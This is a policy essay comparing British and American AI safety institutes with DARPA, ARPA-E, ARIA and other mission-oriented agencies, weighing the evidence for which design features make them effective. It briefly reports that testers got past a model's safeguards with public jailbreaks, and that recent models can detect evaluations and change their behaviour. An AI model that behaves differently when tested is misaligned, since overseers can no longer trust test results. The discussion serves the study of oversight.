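# What makes government AI safety bodies effective: lessons from mission-oriented agencies

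## What AI safety institutes and mission-oriented agencies do, and what counts as effective

An AI safety institute is a state technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) titled its chapter on managing AI risk "A Public Problem in Private Hands". A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These companies own the models, employ most of the people who know how to make them, and decide what to release and when. Governments are still responsible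 for national security and public safety, so they want to know what the models can do and to have some influence over their development.

Governments have looked to older mission-oriented agencies for ways to do this. A mission-oriented agency is a public body with one stated goal and more freedom than an ordinary department in how it hires, spends and decides. The most famous is DARPA, the American defence research agency founded in 1958. Other governments have copied its way of running research as the "ARPA model". A more recent example is the UK Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Covid-19 vaccines for Britain in 2020. Admirers attribute much of these agencies' success to their design. It is less obvious that the same design would give influence to a small body that examines other people's products.

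### Funders, buyers and testers

An ARPA-model agency funds research. It hires experts for a few years as programme managers, who each design a research programme, choose the laboratories and firms to carry it out, and direct or stop projects largely at their own discretion. A vaccine taskforce buys vaccines. Britain's taskforce ordered them while they were still in trials, partly through at-risk funding, which means paying for development or manufacture before anyone knows whether the product will work. An AI safety institute tests AI systems that it neither funds nor buys.

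A company gives the institute access to a model, often before release (pre-deployment testing), and the institute's staff try to find out what harm someone could do with it. In *Our First Year*, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, described three methods. Automated benchmarks give a quick measure of a model's capabilities from its answers to hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. Human uplift studies resemble randomised trials. Novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure whether help from the model makes them better at it. Ilott and Leung stressed that the results are not safety certificates, that AISI never endorses a model, and that the companies remain responsible for the safety of what they make.

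This puts the institute in a weaker bargaining position than its supposed models. A laboratory that turns DARPA down loses a grant, and a manufacturer that turned the Vaccine Taskforce down lost a very large order. An AI company has already raised its money elsewhere and can sell its model without the institute's help, so if it refuses a test it loses only some free expert scrutiny and some goodwill. A lesson from DARPA or the vaccine programmes therefore applies to the institute only if it does not depend on the agency's money. For example, a programme manager's freedom to stop a project matters a great deal at an agency that pays for the project, but it would hardly matter at the institute, because investors fund the AI companies' work.

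Some testers do have leverage. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke compared CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose staff crash cars into walls, publish the data and then prescribe national safety standards. The car regulator neither funds nor buys the cars on the market, but it has legal authority. A tester without legal authority can still have leverage if customers care about its results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement body that houses CAISI, has tested facial recognition software since 2017. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily and NIST ranks them by accuracy, which helps buyers choose between brands. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues for treating frontier models the same way. AISI's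 practice differs, since it gives no endorsements and keeps some of its results confidential.

The three roles overlap somewhat. AISI pays outside researchers through grants and bounties, so it is also a small funder, though more of academics than of the companies it tests. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement. If large government orders came to depend on these evaluations, CAISI would gain something like a buyer's leverage.

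### How the two institutes began

AISI began as a plan for something closer to a buyer of AI. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a UK government press release of 24 April 2023, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce". Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The £100 million was for foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The plan included safety from the start, but as a quality of the systems that Britain would build and adopt. The taskforce was to report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Until ministers appointed a chair, their adviser was Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Britain modelled on DARPA.

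The technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth became chair of the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce. In the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, described the taskforce as "empowered with authority and agility". According to a ministerial statement to Parliament, the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. Two months later, at the first international AI safety summit, the government launched the AI Safety Institute, and by then the work was mainly testing. The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce therefore applies to an earlier plan, which included a good deal of building and buying. An outside chair and a direct line to the Prime Minister could easily carry over to the later plan, but the purchasing power that had made vaccine companies want to deal with the state could not.

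On 14 February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute, which Brookings interpreted as a shift towards national security and crime. By its own description, it is still a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ilott and Leung had written in late 2024 that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which they thought would give it both power and independence.

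The American institute has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it within NIST. On 3 June 2025 (Carvao, 2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Carvao saw this as a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". The third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It very probably follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) and directs every federal department and agency to write "superintelligence" instead (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The new name was in use by 12 October, when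 it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Much of the centre's published work carries the name CAISI, which is still the most convenient name for the body across its whole history.

The US centre has relied on voluntary cooperation under every name it has had. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its current duties are to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. It also has to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task with no obvious connection to safety testing.

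### Four features of design

People who credit the success of DARPA or the vaccine programmes to their design usually have one or more of four features in mind.

Hiring covers whom a body can recruit, how fast, at what pay and for how long. Ordinary civil service rules favour open competition and fixed pay scales, and both make it harder to compete with technology companies for staff. One way round these rules is Britain's "appointment by exception", a time-limited civil service appointment without the usual fair and open competition.

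Freedom to buy and contract means the ability to spend money quickly and on unusual terms. The main US tool for this is the other transaction agreement, a government contract exempt from most standard procurement rules. Vaccine buyers wanted this freedom so they could place huge orders early. An AI safety institute can use it for smaller purchases, such as computing power, testing tools and outside research.

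Leadership includes the knowledge, reputation and contacts of the person in charge. It also includes the body's position in government, meaning whom the head reports to and how easily a minister can redirect or overrule the work. Hogarth's taskforce reported to the Prime Minister, while CAISI belongs to a standards body inside the Commerce Department.

Access to industry means what the body can see of companies' models, staff and plans, and whether companies give that access voluntarily or because the law requires it. For both AI institutes, access is mostly voluntary. Officials who depend on a company's goodwill may come to see things the company's way. The sociologist Peter Evans used the term "embedded autonomy" for the desirable combination, in which a state body has close enough ties to industry to understand it but remains independent enough not to serve it.

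A body that does well on one of the four features will often do well on the others, which makes it hard to tell which of them made it effective. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" on its website as a reason to work there, so access helps with hiring. The same page mentions senior staff who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they presumably help with access.

### From resources to changed decisions

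An institute's admirers and critics often mean different things by "effective." These meanings can be arranged as a chain: resources, access, findings, and changed decisions by companies or governments.

The American institute's early record illustrates the links. Its resources were staff, money and computers, though CAISI has never had much money; the Associated Press put its allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It gained access in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let it examine major new models before and after release. On 19 November it published its findings on an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was more capable than its predecessor in every area tested, and the testers got past its safeguards with "jailbreaks", tricks for making a model answer forbidden questions, that were already public. The findings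 alone do not show that any decision changed as a result, such as Anthropic strengthening the safeguards or restricting who could use the model, or a government taking action.

Each step can succeed while the next one fails. Funding an institute does not oblige a company to grant it access. Access can be too brief or too shallow to yield much, and even a thorough test can mislead, because recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). A sound finding may have no effect because the company already knew about the problem or has a launch date to keep. The timing of publication can also obscure whether a finding had any effect. The American institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after the model's public release. The testing took place before release, so OpenAI may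 have had the results in time, but an outsider cannot tell from the publication whether they made any difference.

The institutes say they aim to influence AI development. AISI wants "to affect how AI is developed", and NIST announced in 2024 that the American institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. The institutes can most easily count earlier steps, such as model evaluations. Ilott and Leung reported evaluations of 16 models in AISI's first year. That is a respectable number for a new body, but it measures access and findings rather than influence on development.

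The gap has an institutional cause. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three-part test of accountability: someone must be able to observe the conduct, demand a justification for it, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. A voluntary tester can help observe the conduct and perhaps ask awkward questions about it. Ministers, legislators, customers or the company itself decide on the consequences, so the institute's influence always depends on someone else's decision.

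The chain is a simplification, because some steps can sometimes be skipped. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Institutes can test these models without anyone's permission, and CAISI has evaluated several Chinese ones. Governments can also change companies' behaviour without test results. Diplomacy, for example, led 16 AI companies to commit at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models. A company may even take more care because it expects a test. Confidentiality also makes influence harder to verify, because AISI cannot publish results that contain sensitive material. Some changed decisions may never become public, and outsiders have no good way to check an institute's private claims to have caused them.

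### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Claiming that a design feature caused an agency's success means claiming that the agency would have done worse without it. Hardly any evidence about government bodies directly shows whether that is true.

Case histories can show in detail how decisions were made, for example by following a programme manager through an argument over funding and showing how the freedom to ignore a committee mattered. But historians mostly write about agencies that became famous, and a feature that all of these share may have been just as common among the failures that nobody wrote up. Comparing a few cases only partly helps. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, including AISI as a pre-deployment evaluator, and concluded that six cases "support pattern identification, not causal inference". The arrangements dealing with the most capable AI also tended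 to have the weakest institutional design, so either could explain the strain on them. It is similarly hard to tell which of DARPA's features explains its success, because it combines expert managers, flexible contracts and a wealthy military customer.

Statistical studies cover many more projects or officials and can adjust for some of the differences between them. But agencies do not assign managers to projects at random, and a good manager may get the promising projects. These studies also need something to count, and patents or papers measure influence only roughly. An experiment avoids the problem of non-random assignment by randomising the feature being studied, so it gives the best evidence of that feature's effects. However, researchers can randomise only some features. A government might let them randomise a pay offer or a job advertisement, but it will not choose at random which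 agencies get the Prime Minister's backing.

Official reviewers and auditors can read documents and question staff that outside scholars cannot reach, and they can compare what an agency delivered with what it promised. They seldom estimate what would have happened if the agency had been designed differently. An audit office also has less reason to be lenient than a department reviewing its own success.

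Administrative records, such as budgets, pay scales, contracts and signed agreements, are often the most dependable evidence. They show what a body had and did, and when, which covers the first two links of the chain well and the last one poorly. They can also be used to check news reports. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. But NIST's own list of announcements includes a draft guide, under the centre's newest name, to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, with public comment open until 22 February 2027. CAISI therefore either never stopped publishing entirely or has since resumed.

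## Case histories of DARPA and the agencies modelled on it

DARPA has no research laboratories of its own. In 2009 it had roughly 100 programme managers and a budget of about $3 billion a year, which it spent on research in universities and companies. Accounts of the ARPA model mostly describe what those managers do and who can overrule them.

### How a programme runs

DARPA borrows scientists and engineers from universities and companies to work as managers for three to five years. According to *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, a 2009 article by the technology policy scholar Erica Fuchs in *Issues in Science and Technology*, new managers have to learn what the armed forces need. Senior officers work in DARPA's building as liaisons, and managers visit bases around the country. Managers also look for technologies that might meet those needs. Every July, 20 to 30 leading scientists and engineers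 spent nearly a month discussing future defence research with about 20 managers. For the rest of the year, the managers travelled between laboratories to find out what people were working on.

The manager then designs a programme, a group of projects that together might reach one military goal. For a computing goal, this could mean paying for new materials, chip designs and software at the same time. To fund a project, the manager needs to persuade only the head of the office and the director of DARPA.

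A typical research council has outside experts score proposals and funds those with the highest scores. A DARPA manager can ask experts for advice but does not have to follow their ranking, so the manager can back an idea that divides the experts, or pay two teams to try rival solutions to the same problem. One manager told Fuchs about funding IBM and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to develop competing kinds of silicon film for chips, and both succeeded.

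How tightly DARPA's managers control projects has depended on the agency's director. George Heilmeier, who took over in 1975, required every proposal to include answers to six questions, including how to measure success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. Under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, researchers typically had six to nine months to reach a technical target before a "go/no-go" review. Stopping a project frees its money for a more promising one. If a project works, the manager tries to hand the technology over to the armed forces or a company, because DARPA does not support it indefinitely.

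### The manager as a connector

In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs drew on fifty interviews from 2006 to 2008 to follow four chip technologies through one DARPA office. The case of silicon-germanium chips shows how a programme can begin. Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles, brought a manager a graph with two data points showing how adding germanium changed an electrical property of silicon. The manager said that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third. Woo faxed it the next day and received a small grant. The manager then phoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM, learned that IBM had noticed the same effect, and gave Meyerson about $2 million.

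The manager was also in touch with Eugene Fitzgerald, the founder of the chip materials company AmberWave. Fitzgerald and Meyerson never published or patented anything together, and leading scientists tend to guard their early ideas. Fuchs suggests that the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three researchers were doing. DARPA then required the people it funded to present their work to one another at workshops, although companies could share some details with the manager alone. The manager also described DARPA's money as "the validation for IBM to spend their own money".

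Fuchs checked the interviews against archives and publication records, so this is good evidence of how managers work. It is weaker evidence that they changed the outcome, because IBM was already studying silicon-germanium when the manager rang, and nobody can say how much later it would have made the chips without DARPA.

An AI safety institute could occupy a position similar to DARPA's. Its staff see unreleased models from several competing companies, so they may notice that two companies' models have the same weakness before either company knows the other's model has it. But DARPA could make researchers share their work because it was paying them. An institute that relies on voluntary access can only propose a workshop, and if it passes one company's secrets to another, it will probably lose both companies' cooperation.

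### Where the model should work

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney tried to define the model and its limits in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019). They name four organisational features: administrative flexibility, programmes designed by their managers, discretion in choosing projects, and active management of those projects. They expect these features to suit research that serves a mission in an area where the innovation system is inefficient, so that good ideas go unfunded or fail to reach the people who could use them. The technology should also be early on its "S-curve", the typical path of a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits.

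AI safety testing only partly meets the condition about a mission. Both institutes have a purpose that most people could state in a sentence, though CAISI also has to defend American companies against foreign regulation. But their testing has no end point, because it has to start again with each new model, whereas a DARPA programme can end with a working prototype.

Research on testing frontier models fits the condition that the technology be at an early stage well. The models themselves already attract enormous private investment and are improving fast without any help from a programme manager, but the methods for testing them are much less mature, and nobody has a reliable way round models' ability to detect a test. Running an established set of tests on each new release is closer to a technical service, and it needs dependable staff and computers more than it needs high-risk research.

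The innovation system for AI safety is probably inefficient in the relevant sense. A company has good reason to pay for research that improves its own product, and less reason to pay for a test that its competitors could use for free or that might embarrass it. Grants can help with this, but they do much less to give an institute access to the models it wants to examine, because companies own them.

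The ARPA model therefore suits the part of an institute that funds or conducts research into better tests and safeguards. It offers little help with getting a company to hand over a model or act on test results. Azoulay and colleagues wrote about research funding, so these problems were outside their scope.

### Close to industry, or independent of it

DARPA's managers come from the research community they fund and usually return to it, which gives them excellent contacts but also an obvious conflict of interest. Evans's concept of embedded autonomy describes how a state would keep such contacts while avoiding the conflict. Officials should sit within "a concrete set of social ties that binds the state to society", as Fuchs quotes Evans, so that they and industry can keep renegotiating their goals, but they must also be able to refuse what industry asks for.

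In the industrialising countries Evans studied, above all South Korea, much of the autonomy came from the civil service. Officials won their posts on merit, spent their careers in government and felt loyal to it. DARPA's managers stay for only a few years, so any independence they have probably comes from the military mission, which gives them a reason to refuse requests, and the budget, which makes other people want to please them. AI safety institutes have copied DARPA's short terms and recruitment from industry. They also have a mission but no comparable budget, so their staff may find it harder to stay independent of companies that once employed them and might do so again.

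In *Mission critical*, Breznitz, Ornston and Samford (2018) compare eight innovation agencies and object to embedded autonomy as a general recipe. They argue that an agency fairly close to industry and fairly independent of it gives up the advantages of specialising. Denmark's GTS institutes, which sell technical services to firms, illustrate the effects of very close ties. The government pays for only about a tenth of their work, and 57 per cent of the country's medium and large firms collaborate with one. The institutes are very good at solving their clients' existing problems, but they seldom do risky long-term research because no client asks for it.

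Breznitz and colleagues put DARPA at the other extreme, among agencies independent of established industry, and mention its "relatively weak ties to industry". Fuchs, however, describes DARPA managers who phone IBM and bring rival companies together in workshops. The disagreement is odd, because Breznitz and colleagues take much of their account of DARPA's managers from Fuchs. The accounts can both be right if they concern different decisions. The armed forces set the problem, and researchers and companies help the manager find a solution. For an AI safety institute, that would mean close technical contact with the companies while someone outside them decides which risks to test for. If the institute let the companies decide, it would come to resemble a GTS institute, useful to its clients but unlikely to look for risks they had not thought of.

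### The American imitators

Several US departments have set up an ARPA of their own, and the one in the Department of Homeland Security is the least admired. Congress authorised the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) in 2002. Two years later its director, David Bolka, told Government Executive that the name was "a little bit of an unfortunate title" because it made everybody think of DARPA (*Homeland Security research agency has lofty vision*, 2004). Only about 10 per cent of HSARPA's work was comparable to DARPA's. HSARPA was therefore hardly a test of whether the model works outside the Pentagon, and is better evidence that a government can adopt the ARPA name without DARPA's method.

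Bonvillian, in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*, calls the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA) and the Energy Department's ARPA-E closely comparable to DARPA. IARPA serves the intelligence agencies, which can tell its managers what they need much as the armed forces do at DARPA, but ARPA-E has no such customer. Fuchs wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that ARPA-E's managers would have to consult experts on the environment, national security and economic growth to find out what energy technology the country needs, and that for cars alone they would have to ask drivers, manufacturers, suppliers and environmental leaders.

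ARPA-E also started slowly. Congress approved it in August 2007 but did not fund it until February 2009. When Fuchs wrote about it that year, it had one programme manager and no director. Researchers have since measured its results more closely than those of any other agency modelled on DARPA, but in 2018 Breznitz and colleagues still considered its impact "open to interpretation".

ARPA-H, the health version of DARPA, began with larger promises. In 2021 Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, presented the plan to advisers of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* reported that the agency would copy DARPA's limited terms for its director and its freedom to start and stop funding "at a moment's notice". Lander admitted that the draft mission was "a little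 bit inspired by the way DARPA talks". New drugs commonly take more than a decade to reach patients, so ARPA-H could be working as planned and still have produced few of them. So far it is evidence of little beyond the model's appeal to politicians.

### Britain's ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the imitator with the closest connection to AI safety. It is legally separate from its sponsoring department. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the minister can veto the chair's choice of chief executive only in the interests of national security. The 2022 Act that created ARIA lets it give particular weight to research "that carries a high risk of failure". ARIA is also exempt from the ordinary public procurement rules and is not covered by the Freedom of Information Act. Not having to answer information requests saves its small staff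 some work, but makes it harder for outsiders to find out why ARIA chose one project over another.

ARIA uses its freedom to set pay. The chief executive's salary was £380,000 to £385,000 on a full-year basis, plus £40,000 to £45,000 in performance pay. The median employee earned £92,925. ARIA had 86 staff in March 2026, and more than a third of its full-time equivalent posts were fixed-term. The new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had been a programme manager at DARPA and later ran one of its offices.

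ARIA's spending rose from £30.7 million in 2024–25 to £152.3 million in 2025–26, as its first programmes moved from planning to research, but it left £31.7 million of its authorised limit unspent. Public bodies often hurry to use up their budgets before the year ends. ARIA says it deliberately does not, because its programme directors (its name for programme managers) need to be free to stop projects and move money. That is a good principle, but the underspend does not prove that ARIA followed it, since a young agency that was slow to sign contracts would also have money left over.

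Individual programmes provide better evidence of active management. ARIA doubled its investment in Scaling Compute, a programme to find cheaper ways to run AI, and changed the direction of parts of Safeguarded AI, which began as an attempt to give mathematical guarantees about the behaviour of AI systems. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, said the agency had made "bold revisions" to keep up with rapid advances in AI. ARIA also paused development of the first programme in a research area called Collective Flourishing while the programme's director was on extended leave, which shows how much the model depends on individual directors. Although ARIA's purpose is to manage actively, it lists "Portfolio management too passive" among its main strategic risks.

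ARIA's results so far are mostly signs of activity. It approved eight new programmes against a target of seven, bringing the total to 15, and it supports more than 200 research teams. One of its partners has helped scientists and engineers start 26 companies, which have raised more than £7.5 million. Fisher's best example of speed is a battery for Arctic observation that went from concept to prototype in three months. She estimates that the same work could have taken up to four years with traditional funding, but this is ARIA's own comparison, and no second team did the work with traditional funding to test it. None of this counts against ARIA, which is only about three years old, but Britain cannot yet cite it as evidence that the ARPA model works there.

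In July 2025 ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with AISI. This looks like a sensible division of labour, with ARIA funding high-risk research into new safety methods and AISI testing them on real models. ARIA also has close links with industry. Google DeepMind is an unpaid partner, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, advises ARIA.

### The case for being small and ignored

Most of these agencies started with a powerful patron or hoped to find one. In *The Revolutionary Power of Peripheral Agencies*, Breznitz and Ornston (2013) argue that this can be a mistake, because radical new policies are more likely to come from agencies with little money and little prestige. Scholars of industrial policy had long admired the "pilot agency", a strong body at the centre of government that coordinates everyone else. Breznitz and Ornston accept that such an agency can help mature industries grow.

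Their best example is Sitra, a Finnish innovation fund set up in 1968 under the supervision of the Bank of Finland. Its 145 million euro endowment was so small by official standards that the bank and the rest of the civil service effectively ignored the fund. Large companies had no reason to deal with Sitra either, since they could go to the trade ministry. So Sitra worked with neglected firms in industries such as electronics. It pioneered research grants in the 1970s, while other Finnish organisations were investing in heavy equipment, and moved into venture capital in the 1980s. Larger agencies later adopted both ideas. Finland went from one of the least research-intensive countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, to one of the most innovative in the world.

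Israel's Office of the Chief Scientist followed a similar course in a very different country. It also began with a small budget and a low profile, and looked for companies that existing policy had neglected. It later created programmes for venture capital, business incubators and cooperation between universities and industry. Breznitz and colleagues added Taiwan as a further example in 2018. The semiconductor work at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, which led to the chipmakers UMC and TSMC, never had more than $5 million a year. Taiwan's defence research institute had a budget roughly ten times that of the whole civilian institute.

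On this argument, weakness might help an agency because ministers who have never heard of it do not interfere, and big companies that expect nothing from it do not lobby it. If it cannot afford large projects, it has to try small ones and find partners to share the work. Failed projects lose little money and attract little notice. Success is more dangerous because it brings attention. After Sitra won credit for Finland's technology boom, parliament took over its supervision and increasingly influenced its agenda. Insiders and outsiders agree that Sitra became less radical.

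The histories of better-connected agencies fit this argument. Singapore's research agency, A*Star, was so well funded that by 2005 its institutes accounted for 38 per cent of the country's spending on biomedical research, more than the entire private sector. But another government body, which wanted to attract multinational companies, gained influence over A*Star's leadership and changed its plans to serve that goal. Chile's development agency, CORFO, answers to a council that includes five ministers. In 2016 only five of CORFO's 62 new policy instruments were aimed at new industries.

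An agency also needs someone to keep it alive and use its work. Sitra could start projects but depended on larger bodies to expand them, and it often had to wait for a crisis before they would listen. DARPA needed protection too. Breznitz and colleagues count it as peripheral, but they also say its relationship with the armed forces shields it from short-term political pressure. Calling an agency with $3 billion a year and the Pentagon's backing peripheral rather stretches the term. If the label fits both DARPA and Sitra, it cannot simply mean poor and obscure. Both had a sponsor that protected them and mostly let them choose their own methods.

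For AI safety institutes, the most important detail in the Finnish story may be that the large companies ignored Sitra. This did not matter, because Sitra could work with small firms and help them grow. An AI safety institute cannot do the same, because a handful of very large companies own the frontier models. If those companies feel free to ignore the institute, it can test only what they publish. Obscurity might suit a team that is inventing new evaluation methods, but the case for a powerful sponsor is much stronger when an institute needs access to the companies' models.

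Agencies may no longer be able to stay obscure. In *The Politics of Partial Success* (2018), Breznitz and Ornston concluded that their own model was less likely to succeed now that politicians pay more attention to innovation. AI attracts more political attention than most other parts of innovation policy.

### Cases chosen because they succeeded

Nearly all these histories are of agencies that somebody already admired. Breznitz and colleagues say they studied only successful agencies because they wanted to compare kinds of success. That suits their purpose, and their 456 interviews make the cases unusually detailed, but the cases cannot show how many small, neglected agencies achieved nothing. There are probably a good many, since an agency with no money and no supporters in government is easy to close. *How innovation agencies work* (Glennie and Bound, 2016) looked for evaluations of whole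 innovation agencies, as opposed to single programmes, and found very few good ones.

Access to agencies is also a problem. *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (2023) compares DARPA with the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science. The study included interviews with some of DARPA's top officials, but the agency would not provide the data or names needed for a random sample of staff or researchers. The study relied instead on people at MIT and others they knew or recommended. Fuchs also found many interviewees through earlier ones, though she checked the list against DARPA's online archives. People found this way are likely to have benefited from DARPA and to think well of it.

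DARPA's success is harder to transfer because it has a military customer. The armed forces tell managers what problems to solve and may buy the result. The economist David Mowery and others have argued that this early market was essential. Fuchs disagrees and points to computing. The government owned most computers in 1960, when DARPA began funding the field, but by the 1990s commercial technology was ahead of the military's and DARPA was still supporting useful work. The example shows that DARPA can do without a military buyer once an industry is large. It doesn't show the same for new industries, because the government was computing's main customer when the industry was small. Fuchs accepts that a new technology needs some market, and suggests a price on carbon to create one for clean energy. An AI safety institute would need an equivalent, such as a government buyer or an insurer that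 cared about its test results.

The hardest problem is separating the effects of DARPA's features, because the agency has had most of them together since the 1960s. The freedom that admirers praise has also produced failures. Project AGILE, a secret DARPA programme during the Vietnam War, ran for about a decade under an official whose work the agency's directors could barely see. Much of that work was amateurish. Discretion worked badly there, apparently because nobody was in a position to stop the project.

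Changes within DARPA partly address the problem, since the agency kept its mission and most of its legal powers while its directors changed. Under Tether, the share of funding going to university researchers fell by nearly half, and many programmes required universities and start-ups to team up with large established companies. Computer scientists complained that the old DARPA was dead. Fuchs found that managers in the office she studied still brought people together, spread knowledge and vouched for new technologies, but now mainly among companies. She concluded that these informal habits were the lasting core of the model, and that imitators who copied the organisation chart would miss them. Her evidence shows that the habits survived a change of director, but not whether the technology turned out better or worse under Tether. Two of the four technologies she studied were still unfinished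 when she wrote.

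## Statistical studies and experiments on agencies and officials

Case histories cannot show what DARPA would have achieved under different rules. Evidence from its energy counterpart, ARPA-E, comes closer, because ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals but lets its programme directors ignore the scores. Researchers can therefore compare the projects the directors chose with those a ranking would have chosen. Researchers have tested some other features of government bodies more rigorously. Economists worked with governments to randomise purchasing rules in Pakistan and salary offers in Mexico, and a scoring system in the US Air Force happened to produce something close to a lottery.

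### Overruling the reviewers

In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. Each proposal had three reviewers on average, who scored it out of five. A programme director read the reviews and the applicant's reply to them, then recommended which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agreed. ARPA-E selected 31 per cent of the proposals.

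To measure how often the directors departed from the reviewers' advice, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals each research programme would have funded if it had chosen strictly by average score. A programme on batteries for electric vehicles, for example, received 74 proposals and funded nine, so they set the cutoff at the ninth-highest score. Of the 165 projects in their sample that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent had scored below the cutoff. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been about 69 per cent, so the reviewers did have some influence. An extra point on a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 points under a strict ranking.

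When two proposals had the same average score, the directors also tended to prefer the one that divided the reviewers. A high mark from one enthusiast helped a proposal, while a low mark from a critic did it little harm. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, the preference for disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for proposals with an enthusiast became stronger. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", though this result is less convincing because the word appeared in only 2 per cent of reviews and was one of 15 that Goldstein and Kearney tried.

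The directors did use their freedom, but it is harder to tell whether they used it well. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each finished project had led to a publication, a patent application or commercial progress, such as private investment. Projects from below the line did about as well as the others on most measures. The main exception was that projects with an especially harsh reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

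The finding that projects with low average scores did about as well as the rest is imprecise, because the sample had only 165 projects. About 42 per cent of all the projects led to a patent application, and the estimate for low-scoring projects is compatible with a rate anywhere from 20 percentage points lower to 25 points higher than for the rest. The projects were also recent, and an agency that takes risks might care more about one enormous success in twenty years than about the average number of early patents.

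A bigger problem is that nobody knows what happened to the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down. All 165 projects had a director's approval, so the comparison suggests only that the reviewers' scores did little to predict early results among approved projects. It can't show that the directors chose better than a committee would have. Kearney also invests through a firm that supports some of ARPA-E's companies, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

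Goldstein and Kearney did the statistical work for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) as consultants, so it is not such a repeat. Their method was slightly different. It assumed that each programme funded its highest-ranked proposals until its money ran out, and found that 49 per cent of projects would have missed out. The share ranged from about 30 to 91 per cent between programmes, so some directors seem to have used their discretion much more than others. In the summary, the committee wrote of "strong and consistent evidence" that ARPA-E's choices could do at least as well as those of a system with less discretion. The chapter on operations is more cautious and fits the data better. There, the committee wrote only that there was no evidence so far of poorer results, and that too few projects had finished for a regression analysis.

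Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Li and Agha (2015), cited by the National Academies, found that funded medical research proposals with worse scores produced fewer publications and citations. According to Goldstein and Kearney, Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the same grants and found that scores predicted results only near the very top. The National Academies also cite a less encouraging finding about discretion in recruitment, from Hoffman and colleagues (2015): when managers overrode a hiring test to employ someone with a lower score, that person tended to leave sooner.

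For an AI safety institute, the ARPA-E results are most useful for research grants. They suggest that an expert official can fund a proposal that one reviewer likes and two doubt without obviously wasting the money. The hiring result is a reason for caution about giving officials the same discretion over staff. A director who can appoint people without open competition may still want to give all candidates the same test, and to have a good reason before overriding a candidate's score.

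### Changing and stopping projects

ARPA-E's directors keep their discretion after a project starts. They meet each research team at least once a quarter and rate its progress green, yellow or red. If a team misses a target, the director tries to find out why and may lower the target, postpone it or drop it. If a team meets its targets easily, the director may make the later ones harder.

ARPA-E rarely used its freedom to stop projects, a feature that admirers of the ARPA model often stress. The National Academies counted 25 early terminations among 440 completed projects, but the same chapter elsewhere gives 234 completed projects, so the rate was between 6 and 11 per cent. Smaller changes were much more common. At least 45 per cent of projects gained or lost a target, and probably more did, because ARPA-E's database did not reliably record changes to existing targets. The average project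 was also extended by half a year and received an extra $0.2 million.

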